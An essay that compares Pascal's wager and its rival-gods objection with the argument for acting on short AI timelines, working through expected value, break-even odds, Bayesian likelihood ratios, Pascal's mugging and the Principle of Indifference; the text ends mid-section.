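# The evidence needed for one wager to outweigh its opposite, from Pascal's rival gods to AI timelines

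## Pascal's wager, rival gods and the wager on short AI timelines

A wager argument is an argument for acting on a hypothesis because of what is at stake if it is true, even if another is more likely. In the best-known example, the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) argued that anyone unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence similarly argue that it makes sense to act as if AI powerful enough to transform the world will arrive within a few years, even though it may not, because present efforts would matter most if it did.

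A standard reply to Pascal is that an opposite hypothesis with equally large stakes would favour the opposite act. A critic of the argument about AI can reply in the same way. If the critic is right, neither wager outweighs the other until someone finds evidence that favours one of them. Evidence about gods is scarce and disputed, while evidence about when AI will arrive includes measured trends, expert surveys and quantitative models.

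### Expected value and Pascal's table

All sides rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The player either gains two dollars or loses one, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2, or fifty cents. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so playing is the better choice.

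If the prize drops to two dollars, the sum becomes (1 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 0, and the player has no reason to prefer either course. Because the player can gain as much as they can lose, the choice depends only on the coin's odds, and any reason to suspect that it favours heads would be a reason to play.

The probabilities in such a sum can be credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, as well as the chances of a coin toss. Pascal's argument requires a credence in God's existence.

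Pascal left the argument among the notes for his unfinished *Pensées*, on two sheets full of erasures and insertions, so the tidy modern version is partly a reconstruction. Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists, but Pascal thought that "reason can decide nothing here" and asked what a prudent person should do. In his view, nobody can decline the bet, because everyone lives either as a believer or as an unbeliever. He first treats the bet as a coin toss, with an equal risk of gain and loss. At those odds it would be sensible to stake one life for the chance of winning three, and the believer stands to win an eternity of happy life.

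The even odds are hard to defend (the philosopher Ian Hacking called them "a monstrous premiss"), but Pascal saw that he could do without them. If the prize is infinite, any positive credence in God gives the same answer. The usual table has a row for each act and a column for each way the world might be:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Wager for God** | ∞ | f₁ |
| **Wager against God** | f₂ | f₃ |

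Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values, such as the pleasures a believer gives up or the ordinary life of an unbeliever. Let *p* be the credence that God exists. Wagering for God then has an expected value of (∞ × *p*) + f₁ × (1 − *p*), which is infinite as long as *p* is above zero. Wagering against God has an expected value of (f₂ × *p*) + f₃ × (1 − *p*), which is finite. The argument therefore applies even to someone who gives God one chance in a billion, but not to a strict atheist, whose credence is exactly zero.

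Pascal knew that people cannot simply decide to believe. He advised them to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, and to let belief follow. So the wager is primarily advice about how to act, addressed to people who have not made up their minds about the facts.

### Rival gods

Denis Diderot, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, dismissed the argument by saying that an imam could reason the same way. If the wager needs only an infinite reward and a credence above zero, it works as well for Islam as for Christianity, and nobody can take both wagers. This is the many-gods objection. In the table's second column, "God does not exist" means only that Pascal's Catholic God does not exist, which leaves room for other gods with rewards of their own.

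Later writers showed how easily the list of rival gods grows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such gods "a dime a dozen". J. L. Mackie observed in 1982 that the one church that offers salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile had gone further in 1966, pointing out that for every real number, one can imagine a god who likes contemplating that number above all else.

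Diderot's point that an imam could make the same argument helps the unbeliever less than it may seem to. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, the philosopher Craig Duncan considers a wager with two possible gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. Christian belief and Muslim belief both have infinite expected value, so the wager cannot choose between them. Unbelief still has only finite expected value, so the priest and the imam can both go on telling the atheist to convert.

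An unbeliever might answer by adding a generous god who saves everybody. That makes the expected value of unbelief infinite too, but Duncan thinks the believer has a good reply. Belief is still the safer bet, because a Christian wins if either the generous god or the god who favours Christians exists, while an unbeliever wins only if the generous god does.

What the unbeliever needs is a god who turns the rewards round. This is the sceptic-favouring god, who saves people who believe in no god and annihilates the rest at death. Duncan notes that Jeff Jordan, another philosopher who has written on the wager, traces this god's first appearance as a reply to Pascal to Leslie Stephen in 1898. David Hume had come close to the idea in his *Dialogues*, though without mentioning the wager. If God took offence at human follies, Hume wrote, only the philosophical sceptics, who suspend judgement on such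 lofty subjects, would deserve his indulgence. With the sceptic-favouring god included, the table looks like this:

| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose Christianity** | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| **Choose Islam** | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| **Choose no religion** | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Each row now contains exactly one infinite prize. The unbeliever only has to admit that the new god is not strictly impossible, which is all Pascal asked people to admit about his own god. Actually believing in the new god would forfeit the reward.

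The sceptic-favouring god is an example of a mirror hypothesis, a hypothesis with comparable stakes under which the opposite act is right. A wager argument based on a mirror hypothesis is a counter-wager. Here the wager is "believe, because God may reward believers", and the counter-wager is "do not believe, because a god may reward those who don't".

Duncan thinks the mere possibility of a mirror hypothesis does not cancel the original wager. Anyone offered the same infinite prize at good odds or at terrible odds would take the good odds, and a theory of choice that cannot explain why is flawed. So it matters how probable each god is, and the argument again depends on evidence, which Pascal had hoped to do without. Pascal told people who shrugged at the variety of religions to look at the matter in detail, and was confident that Christianity would have the strongest case. That may be a fair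 demand, but it is a demand for evidence, which is hard to square with his claim that reason can decide nothing.

### The wager on short timelines

People who write about AI are familiar with the many-gods objection. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists rival religions as the first of two major flaws in Pascal's argument. The essay is about AI risk in general. The wager on timelines is narrower and is about which dates people should prepare for, given that the risk deserves attention.

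AI timelines are hypotheses about when transformative AI will arrive. Short timelines put the arrival within a few years and long timelines put it a decade or more away, though authors draw the line in different places. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave an early full statement of the wager on short timelines in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By "soon" he meant within two decades, or by 2035, and by "later" he meant the five or so decades after that. He granted that almost everyone thought a late arrival much more likely, but argued that the field might still be putting too little work into preparing for an early one.

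His main reason was that if AI arrives soon, the only people who can help make it safe are those already working on the problem or about to start. If it arrives late, many others will have had the chance to help, in a richer world that may also be paying more attention. Extra work on a problem usually brings diminishing returns, so a person's work does more good when fewer others contribute. Cotton-Barratt assumed that, for a problem whose difficulty nobody knows, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. The value of one more year of work is then inversely proportional to the total, so a year added to a hundred years of other people's work does ten times as much good as a year added to a thousand.

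His second reason was that people have a better idea of what will be useful if AI comes soon, because the systems involved will probably resemble those they can already study.

Five years later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo stated the practical conclusion more plainly. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), he suggested that AI safety may be more neglected if timelines are short, and that he should perhaps be more inclined to "act as if timelines are short". He distinguished this from how probable short timelines are. He was unsure of the conclusion and posted it as a question for others to answer.

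Delaney makes the same argument from neglect in *What timelines to act on*, and adds that people who take the prospect of a sudden, near-term acceleration in AI seriously have outsized influence because the rest of the world is not taking it very seriously.

### The counter-wager

The philosopher Toby Ord made a slightly older case for patience in July 2014. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* considers when people should do different kinds of work against threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the most pressing risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Waiting would have spared her the mistake. Ord called this problem nearsightedness, because the further away a threat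 is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take.

Some kinds of work, however, gain from an early start. Invested money grows, and training helps for the rest of a career. The sooner a movement finds it is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort it wastes. Recruitment can compound, because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord thought that an hour spent early on building a movement could well yield a hundred hours of work later. He therefore advised people to spend more of the next decade on growth, learning and choosing a direction, and to leave more of the specialised research for later decades.

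That advice depended on when AI would arrive. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, and he concluded that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years off. Someone who expects AI in three years can accept his argument about compound growth and still have no reason to follow a plan that takes twenty years to mature. Ord also allowed exceptions for research that has to proceed in stages, which may need an early start, and for early research that helps to attract money and people.

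*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, restates the patient case now that much earlier dates are under discussion. It compares short, medium and long timelines, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 respectively. (Cotton-Barratt would still have counted 2035 as "soon".) In the note, a timeline's "leverage" is how much good a given effort does if that timeline is correct. Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk that AI systems seize control, but weighs this against the extra years that longer timelines give resources and understanding to grow.

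The examples in the note make the conflict concrete. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less if the decisive year is 2027 than if it is 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use only the safety techniques already available are most valuable if time is short. In the form of Pascal's table:

| | AI arrives soon | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct work now** | Few others have had time to help, so each effort counts for a lot | Much more work follows, and some of the early work misses its target |
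| **Patient building of money, people and knowledge** | Most of the growth comes too late | Decades of growth precede the critical period |

Here the mirror hypothesis is that transformative AI arrives late, and the counter-wager is the case for patience. Even the argument from neglect can support either wager. One reply to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggests that neglect goes with very long timelines as well as short ones, because if AI progress stalled for years, people might lose interest in its dangers and come to see those who had warned of them as alarmists. The replies also point out that people will understand transformative AI better as it approaches, which favours waiting, but that if it is already close, they understand it fairly well today. The reply tentatively concludes that the considerations "roughly cancel out".

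The comparison with Pascal has limits. A person cannot both believe and disbelieve in God, but a research field can divide its people and money between preparing for early and late AI, and Cotton-Barratt recommended something like that. The stakes in the timelines case may be enormous, but neither argument needs them to be infinite, so the probabilities still matter. Late arrival was also the ordinary expectation when Cotton-Barratt wrote, whereas Stephen's god was invented to answer Pascal's wager.

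Evidence can therefore affect the timelines dispute by changing either how likely AI is to arrive early or how much good each kind of work would do if it arrived early or late. In the dispute over rival gods, each god's rewards are part of its description, and most of the disagreement is about whether there is any reason to think one god more likely than another.

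## How big a difference in probability is enough

If two gods both offer infinite rewards, expected value gives no reason to prefer the more likely one. A 90% chance of heaven has the same expected value as a 10% chance, because both are infinite. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, call this the swamping effect of infinity. Pascal's argument relies on this effect, but it also means that only ruling out a rival god could break the tie.

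Choices other than worshipping a rival god can also tie with wagering for God. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads has a one-in-two chance of an infinite expected value, and half of infinity is infinity. The same is true of any act that might lead to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ignoring the wager and going for a hamburger. As long as there is some chance that the person will end up wagering for God anyway, going for the hamburger has the same expected value as wagering for God at the outset.

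Duncan finds this absurd. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, all black except for one white, and a choice between two free lottery tickets. SAFE BET pays a million dollars if someone draws a black marble, and LONG SHOT pays the same if they draw the white one. Everyone would choose SAFE BET, and would choose it even more readily if the prize were a trillion units of happiness. Yet if the prize is infinite happiness, the two tickets have the same expected value, even though the odds are the same as before. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager*, make the same point with a choice between two equally pleasant heavens, where one choice has a 0.999999 probability of success, the other has a 0.000001 probability, and failure means annihilation.

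One repair is to add a tie-breaking rule. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that when expected values are infinite, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability", and Jeff Jordan defends a similar rule. This rule gives the right answer about the lottery tickets. Under it, though, even the slightest lead in probability settles the choice between two gods, and what a believer gives up in this life never affects it.

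Jackson and Rogers suggest another repair. They assume that a person's happiness at any moment is finite, and take the ratio of two rewards as the number of moments grows without limit. If two heavens are equally pleasant, their length cancels out, leaving only the probabilities. The better of their two offers is then 999,999 times as good as the other.

### Duncan's finite prize

Duncan prefers to replace the infinite prize with a finite one. He thinks the idea behind the wager is that salvation is incomparably better than anything in this world, and a large enough finite number, which he calls H for heaven, can represent that. SAFE BET is then worth 0.999999 × H and LONG SHOT only 0.000001 × H, so ordinary expected value gives the right answer without an extra rule.

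A believer might worry that giving salvation a finite value, H, weakens the argument. If someone's credence in God were as low as 1/H, the expected value of salvation would be a single unit, hardly enough to justify a lifetime of worship. Duncan answers that H is "arbitrarily large", so anyone who finds it too small should choose a bigger number. Hájek has objected that a perfect God would not offer a reward that could have been better, and that rival sects could keep raising the value they claim for their own heavens. Duncan replies that H only models incomparable goodness and does not measure how good heaven is.

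Hájek and Jackson show how Pascal's wager can work with a finite prize. Only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so there is a lowest credence among those who give God any chance at all. A prize large enough to persuade the person with that credence will persuade the rest of them too. The standard axioms of expected utility theory exclude infinite values, but they allow a finite prize of this size.

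With H in place of infinity, it is possible to calculate how much likelier one god has to be. Let *p* be the credence that the Christian-favouring god exists and *q* the credence that the sceptic-favouring god does. A Christian receives H in the first case and an unbeliever receives H in the second. All the other payoffs are worldly ones, such as the pleasures and burdens of a religious life. Multiply each of these by its probability and add them up, and call the total B for the believer and N for the unbeliever. Then:

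Expected value of belief = *p*H + B

Expected value of non-belief = *q*H + N

Belief is the better choice if the first sum is larger than the second, which means that (*p* − *q*)H must be larger than N − B. Write *f* for N − B, the net worldly cost of belief, and divide both sides by H:

**Belief beats non-belief if and only if *p* − *q* > *f*/H.**

Suppose that belief reduces worldly happiness by one unit and heaven is worth a million units. For belief to be the better bet, the Christian-favouring god has to be more probable than the sceptic-favouring god by more than one in a million. In Duncan's example, the credences are 0.00002 and 0.00001. The gap is ten in a million, so belief gains ten units of expected value from heaven and loses one unit of worldly happiness. Belief therefore has the higher expected value even though both gods almost certainly do not exist.

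The condition depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so evidence can favour one god and still be too weak. Suppose each god starts with a credence of one in 100,000, and some testimony makes the Christian-favouring god 1% more likely than before without changing the probability of its rival. The difference is now one in ten million, which is too small if heaven is worth a million units but ample if it is worth a billion. Since Duncan lets H be as large as anyone likes, almost any evidence is enough, provided it favours one side.

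That proviso is hard to meet. Duncan doubts that people can judge differences this small, and concludes that nobody can tell which of the two gods is more probable. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues more generally that evidence is rarely precise enough to determine the probabilities of very improbable outcomes, and that people sometimes have good reason to round them down to zero. So although Pascal's wager needs very little evidence, people may be unable to measure a difference that small.

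### Break-even odds for timelines

The wager on AI timelines has finite payoffs from the start, and they need not be equal. Suppose for simplicity that AI will arrive either soon or late, and that someone has to choose between a strategy designed for short timelines and one designed for long timelines. Four numbers describe how much good each would do:

| | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
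| **Short-timelines strategy** | *a* | *c* |
| **Long-timelines strategy** | *b* | *d* |

Each strategy does better in the case it was designed for, so *a* is larger than *b* and *d* is larger than *c*. Write p(short) for the credence that AI comes soon and p(long) for the credence that it comes late. The short-timelines strategy has an expected value of p(short) × *a* + p(long) × *c*, and its rival has p(short) × *b* + p(long) × *d*. The first is larger if

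p(short) × (*a* − *b*) > p(long) × (*d* − *c*).

On the left is what the short-timelines strategy gains if AI comes soon, weighted by the probability that it does. On the right is what it loses if AI comes late, weighted in the same way. Dividing both sides by p(long) and by (*a* − *b*) gives the condition:

**The short-timelines strategy wins if p(short)/p(long) > (*d* − *c*)/(*a* − *b*).**

The fraction on the right gives the break-even odds, at which the two strategies are equally good. With *a* = 10, *b* = 4, *c* = 3 and *d* = 7, the short-timelines strategy does six units better than the other if AI comes soon and four units worse if it comes late, so the break-even odds are 4 to 6, or 2 to 3. As a probability, that is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. At 40%, both strategies have an expected value of 5.8. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a person can think AI will probably come late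 and still be right to prepare for it coming soon.

Doctors make the same calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Treatment helps the sick and has side effects for the healthy, so it is worth giving only when the probability of disease is above some threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's classic formula for this threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). With a benefit of six for the sick and a harm of four for the healthy, the threshold is again 40%.

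Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that the formula requires the probability of the disease and the value of each outcome to be independent, and sometimes they are not. For instance, doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the clot that the treatment was supposed to prevent, so someone who includes the clot in both the probability and the payoffs counts it twice. The same mistake is easy to make with timelines. If "AI comes soon" means "AI comes soon and turns out to be dangerous", the probability already accounts for the chance that AI is harmless, and a planner who also discounts *a* and *b* for that chance has counted it twice.

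The break-even odds depend on how much better one strategy does than the other in each case. If the long-timelines strategy were worth nine units instead of four when AI comes soon, the short-timelines strategy, worth ten, would be only one unit better. The break-even odds would then rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If instead *c*, the value of the short-timelines strategy when AI comes late, were six rather than three, the break-even odds would fall to 1 to 6, or about 14%.

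A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a claim of this second kind. The commenter expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well and do little harm if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well if AI comes early. If so, *d* − *c* is small and *a* − *b* is large, so even a modest probability of short timelines is enough to favor betting on them. Forethought's "leverage" also enters the formula through the four payoffs.

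Multiplying all four payoffs by a million leaves the break-even odds at 2 to 3. So the fact that humanity's future depends on preparing for early AI is not an argument for doing so if humanity's future also depends on what happens when AI comes late. Duncan's condition is different because the worldly cost of belief stays the same however large H becomes. If opposite acts earn the same enormous prize under two rival hypotheses, ordinary costs become negligible and the break-even odds are practically even, so the better act is the one favored by the more probable hypothesis, even if the difference in probability is slight.

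If heaven is worth a million units and one of two rival gods is one percentage point likelier than the other, choosing the likelier one adds about 10,000 units of expected value. In the timelines example, someone whose credence in early arrival is 41%, one point above break-even, gains only 0.1 units by choosing the better strategy. Close to break-even, a small error in the probability makes little difference to expected value. Someone just below 40% needs only weak evidence to change strategy, but they gain much by changing only if the evidence raises their credence well above 40%.

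### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose someone's credence in short timelines is 25%, and the break-even point is 40% as before. They should follow the long-timelines strategy unless they find evidence strong enough to change their mind. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change credences, gives the strength required. In its usual form, the credence in a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is

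p(hypothesis) × p(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / p(evidence).

Work this out for short timelines and for long timelines, and divide one by the other. The probability of the evidence itself appears in both and cancels, which leaves the odds form of the rule:

**New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.**

Here the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if AI is coming soon, divided by its probability if AI is coming late. A credence of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and the break-even odds are 2 to 3, so the likelihood ratio has to be above 2. The evidence must be more than twice as probable if AI is coming soon as it is if AI is coming late. The requirement depends heavily on where a person starts:

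| Credence in short timelines before the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed to pass 40% |
|---|---|
| 5% | above 12.7 |
| 10% | above 6 |
| 25% | above 2 |
| 40% | above 1 |

Someone who starts at 50% has already passed the break-even point, and would need evidence with a likelihood ratio below two-thirds to change strategy.

Suppose a forecaster has a 25% credence in short timelines, and AI systems then pass a demanding test. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening by now if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the credence to 50% and makes the short-timelines strategy better. If the chances had been 30% and 20%, the ratio would have been 1.5 and the credence would have risen only to about 33%. The result would still have been evidence for short timelines, but not enough to act on. If the result had been equally likely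 either way, the ratio would have been 1 and the credence should not have changed, however impressive the systems looked.

The same arithmetic helps decide whether to look for more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives one threshold for testing a patient and another for treating without testing. A test doesn't help the doctor decide if no result could change the treatment. Similarly, a forecast of AI's arrival doesn't help the reader choose between these two strategies if no forecast could move their probability past 40%.

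### Late arrival and harmful acts

So far the mirror hypothesis in the timelines case has been that AI comes late. A critic might instead argue that preparing for early AI could itself do harm. For example, a campaign to warn governments that powerful AI is only a few years away might persuade them to race for it. Preparing would then have been a mistake even though AI did come early.

The hypothesis that AI will arrive late affects the odds, p(short)/p(long), while the hypothesis that an act will do harm lowers the payoffs. Suppose the short-timelines strategy could backfire if AI comes soon, making it worth −10 units instead of 10. A 10% chance of backfiring reduces *a* from 10 to 8 and raises the break-even point from 40% to 50%. A 20% chance reduces *a* to 6 and raises the break-even point to about 67%. At 30%, *a* falls to 4, the same as the long-timelines strategy's payoff if AI comes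 soon. The short-timelines strategy is then no better than its rival even if AI is certain to come soon, and worse if there is any chance it will come late.

The questions of when AI will arrive and whether a warning to governments would start a race also call for different evidence. A measured trend in what AI systems can do may help answer the first but not the second, which requires knowing how governments have reacted to similar warnings. The distinction hardly arises in the religious case, because if the god who favours sceptics exists, that one fact makes Pascal's hypothesis false and belief harmful.

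Philosophers have examined the harmful-act kind of mirror hypothesis in a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom presented as a dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises in return to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

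*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a stranger who comes to Pascal's rescue. The stranger points to the mugger's friends in the alley and asks what would happen if one of them gave Pascal the same reward for refusing to hand over his wallet. Pascal would then lose his happy days by handing it over. The mugger calls the idea outlandish, but he has already insisted that outlandish possibilities deserve some credence.

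The mugger then tries to break the symmetry by pointing out that he, at least, has given his word. Hiller and Hasan use Bayes' rule to reply that a being with such powers would have little need for someone's wallet, so the request is much more probable if the mugger has no powers than if he has them. The likelihood ratio for his having powers is therefore below 1, and his offer is a reason to trust him less.

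They think small chances of good and harm cancel only when each far-fetched outcome on one side has a counterpart on the other with the same probability and the same value. A needless car journey has a slight chance of making the world better through its emissions, but a larger chance of making it worse, so the two do not cancel. By the same standard, a critic who says that preparing for early AI might backfire has to give some reason to think it likely. In the example above, though, the harm does not have to be as likely as the benefit. A 30% chance is enough, because the long-timelines strategy would have done some good in the meantime.

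### Small probabilities and Pascalian ones

A quicker way to reject the wager on short timelines is to class it with the mugger's offer and refuse to let tiny probabilities of huge rewards decide anything. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, thinks people use this reply too readily. He proposes one in a million as a conservative limit, and argues that risks at or above it call for ordinary prudence. Airlines prepare for engine failures that most pilots will never see, and astronomers look for asteroids that are very unlikely to hit the Earth, and nobody objects that the probabilities are too small. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* draws a similar line based on the limits of human judgement, arguing that people can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000 but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion.

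A credence in short timelines can be low and still be far above either limit. The 25% credence in the example above is 250,000 times Lewis's limit, and even a sceptic's credence of 1% is 10,000 times that limit. If the break-even odds are 2 to 3, the sceptic should not take the wager without evidence with a likelihood ratio above 66, but for the ordinary reason that the odds are too long for the payoffs.

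The chance that one person's work will change the outcome is separate and much smaller, and may well be below one in a million. Lewis compares such work to safety engineering, where each inspection or briefing lowers the risk only slightly and many people's efforts together avert the disaster. If one person's contribution is equally small under both timelines, its size doesn't affect the choice between them, because all four payoffs shrink by the same factor and the break-even odds don't change.

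## When nothing favours either hypothesis

Someone who knows only that a coin will land heads or tails has no reason to bet on one side rather than the other. People who say that a wager and its counter-wager cancel treat the two hypotheses like the two sides of that coin. They argue that nobody has evidence for Pascal's god or for the god who favours sceptics, so both should get the same credence. If the prizes are also equal, neither hypothesis gives anyone a reason to act.

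In Duncan's version of the wager, though, even a slightly higher credence in the Christian-favouring god can decide the matter. The critic therefore needs the two gods to get exactly equal credence, or the sceptic's god to get more.

### The Principle of Indifference

The Principle of Indifference would make a person's credences in the two hypotheses exactly equal. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, states it in terms of evidential symmetry. Two propositions are evidentially symmetric for a person who has no more reason to believe either one than the other. If several propositions are mutually exclusive and evidentially symmetric, then on the assumption that one of them is true, a rational person gives each the same credence.

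For the coin, that means a credence of one half in heads, and any other figure would look arbitrary. In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Meacham (2013) gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors, where many people feel they should have a credence of one third that it is behind the first. He suggests that the rule appeals partly because people think they should begin without prejudice, so that only evidence can put one hypothesis ahead of another.

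Greaves shows how the principle can contradict itself. She imagines drawing a book from a shelf on which every cover is a single colour. A person who knows nothing else has no evidence about whether the book will be red, so the principle seems to give "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each. But the person also has no evidence about which colour it will be, so if there are ten possible colours, the principle seems to give red a probability of one tenth.

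Philosophers call a way of dividing up the possibilities a partition, and they call this difficulty the problem of multiple partitions. Counting colours is no more natural than the two-way split, because nothing settles whether turquoise is a separate colour or a kind of blue.

Gods raise the same difficulty. Suppose that exactly one god exists, and that he favours Christians, Muslims or sceptics. Three people with no further evidence could divide the possibilities in three ways:

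| Partition | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gods, all equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A god who rewards religion, or one who rewards doing without it | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The Christian-favouring god, or some other | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Christianity and unbelief tie in the first row. Unbelief leads by a quarter of H in the second, and Christianity leads by the same amount in the third.

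Another philosopher, Roger White, argued in 2010 that the principle is not to blame for such contradictions, and Greaves finds his argument persuasive. It is easiest to follow with a factory that makes square plates with sides of up to two feet. Someone who knows nothing else about the plates might claim two things:

- She has no more reason to think that a plate's side is under one foot than that it is over one foot.
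- She has no more reason to put its area between 0 and 1 square feet than between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4.

A side under one foot means an area in the first of these four bands, and a longer side means an area in one of the other three. Her first claim therefore makes the first band symmetric with the other three together, while her second makes it symmetric with the second band alone. The two claims together imply that she has no more reason to think the plate is in one of the top three bands than to think it is in the second, which is absurd because the second band is only one of those three.

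She reaches the absurdity without assigning a credence to anything, so she hasn't used the Principle of Indifference. White concludes that one of her claims about symmetry is false.

If he is right, people can be mistaken about whether their evidence is symmetric, even when they can think of no reason to favour either side. Gallow notes in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* that White and John Maynard Keynes defend only a weak form of the principle, on which evidentially symmetric propositions deserve equal credence. The weak form does not imply that all the possibilities a person recognises are symmetric when there is no evidence. A critic of Pascal who relies on it still has to show that the two gods are symmetric, and a lack of evidence about either god is not enough to show this.

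Meacham argues that White's defence fails. The way it strings comparisons together can also be doubted. Someone may be unable to say whether she has more reason to believe that the book is red or that it is raining in a town she has never heard of. She may also be unable to compare the rain with the book's being red or blue. Yet she clearly has more reason to believe that the book is red or blue than that it is red. So having no more reason to believe one thing than another does not always mean having equal reason to believe both. Sometimes the two cannot be compared, and this may be true of rival gods.

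Some philosophers doubt that a person without evidence is required to have one particular credence. Meacham describes someone who has just come into existence and asks how confident she should be that several thousand chickens are nearby. Neither a credence of 0.7 nor one of 0.1 seems required. If more than one starting credence is reasonable, a person who begins by thinking Pascal's god slightly more likely than the rival god has made no mistake, and the critic cannot insist that the wagers cancel out for her.

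Weatherson objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair faces a risk, while one who knows nothing about the coin is uncertain, and giving both a credence of one half in heads hides the difference. Giving the second gambler an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities, would show it. However, *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) summarises an argument by White against such ranges, which uses a coin example.

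In *Principles of Indifference* (2019), Eva tries to rescue the rule by restating it in terms of which of two claims a person is more confident about. One restatement leads to plainly irrational beliefs, but Eva finds another that is consistent. But comparisons of confidence alone would not show that two expected values are equal, because calculating expected value requires numerical probabilities.

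### Reversed stories

Greaves accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version is true. She uses such a version to answer a worry about the distant effects of ordinary acts. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. The delays affect who meets whom and which children they conceive, and those children and their descendants will do a great deal of good and harm. That good or harm could outweigh the benefit to the woman.

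Greaves thinks the distant effects almost certainly do not even out. She compares them to a random walk, in which each step goes left or right by chance. The steps partly cancel, but the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps lead about ten times as far. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50% confident that helping the woman will turn out better in the long run than walking past.

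What cancels, she argues, is the contribution these effects make to expected value. Let A1 be helping the woman and A2 be walking on. Let E1 and E2 be two possible futures, one of which contains a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Perhaps A1 would lead to E1 and A2 to E2. But there is a reversed story in which A1 leads to E2 and A2 leads to E1, and nothing favours either. Write *r* for the credence in the first story, *s* for the credence in the reversed one, and V for how much better E1 is than E2. Together the two stories add this to the case for A1:

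*r*V − *s*V = (*r* − *s*)V

If *r* and *s* are equal, the result is zero, even if V is enormous. The same goes for every other pair of unforeseeable effects, so only the foreseeable ones affect the decision.

James Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the Principle of Indifference, which he rejects. Greaves replies that everyone needs some form of it. Medical researchers, for example, usually interpret trials by starting from a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly until the data come in. She admits that philosophers do not yet know how to restrict the principle correctly. But she thinks it clearly applies to the old woman, because every story in which helping her produces a dictator has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which walking past her does.

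A footnote in *Cluelessness* limits the argument. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if people have clear overall reason to think it more likely after one act than after another, even if it is extremely unlikely after both. For example, dying in a crash on a short drive is very unlikely with or without a seat belt, but there is good reason to think the belt makes death less likely, and no equally good reason to think the opposite. Here *r* is larger than *s*, and the difference counts in proportion to V.

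So someone defending a wager against its opposite has to show that the act makes the outcome more likely than the alternative would, but not that the outcome is likely. Greaves calls cases like the old woman's "simple cluelessness". In "complex cluelessness", people have real reasons on both sides and cannot tell how to weigh them.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan use a similar pairing to rescue Pascal from the mugger who wants his wallet. Earlier in their dialogue, Pascal tries to protect himself by setting the probability that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss at 1/(1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000)). However many days the mugger promises, the expected reward is then less than a millionth of a day, too little to justify handing over the wallet.

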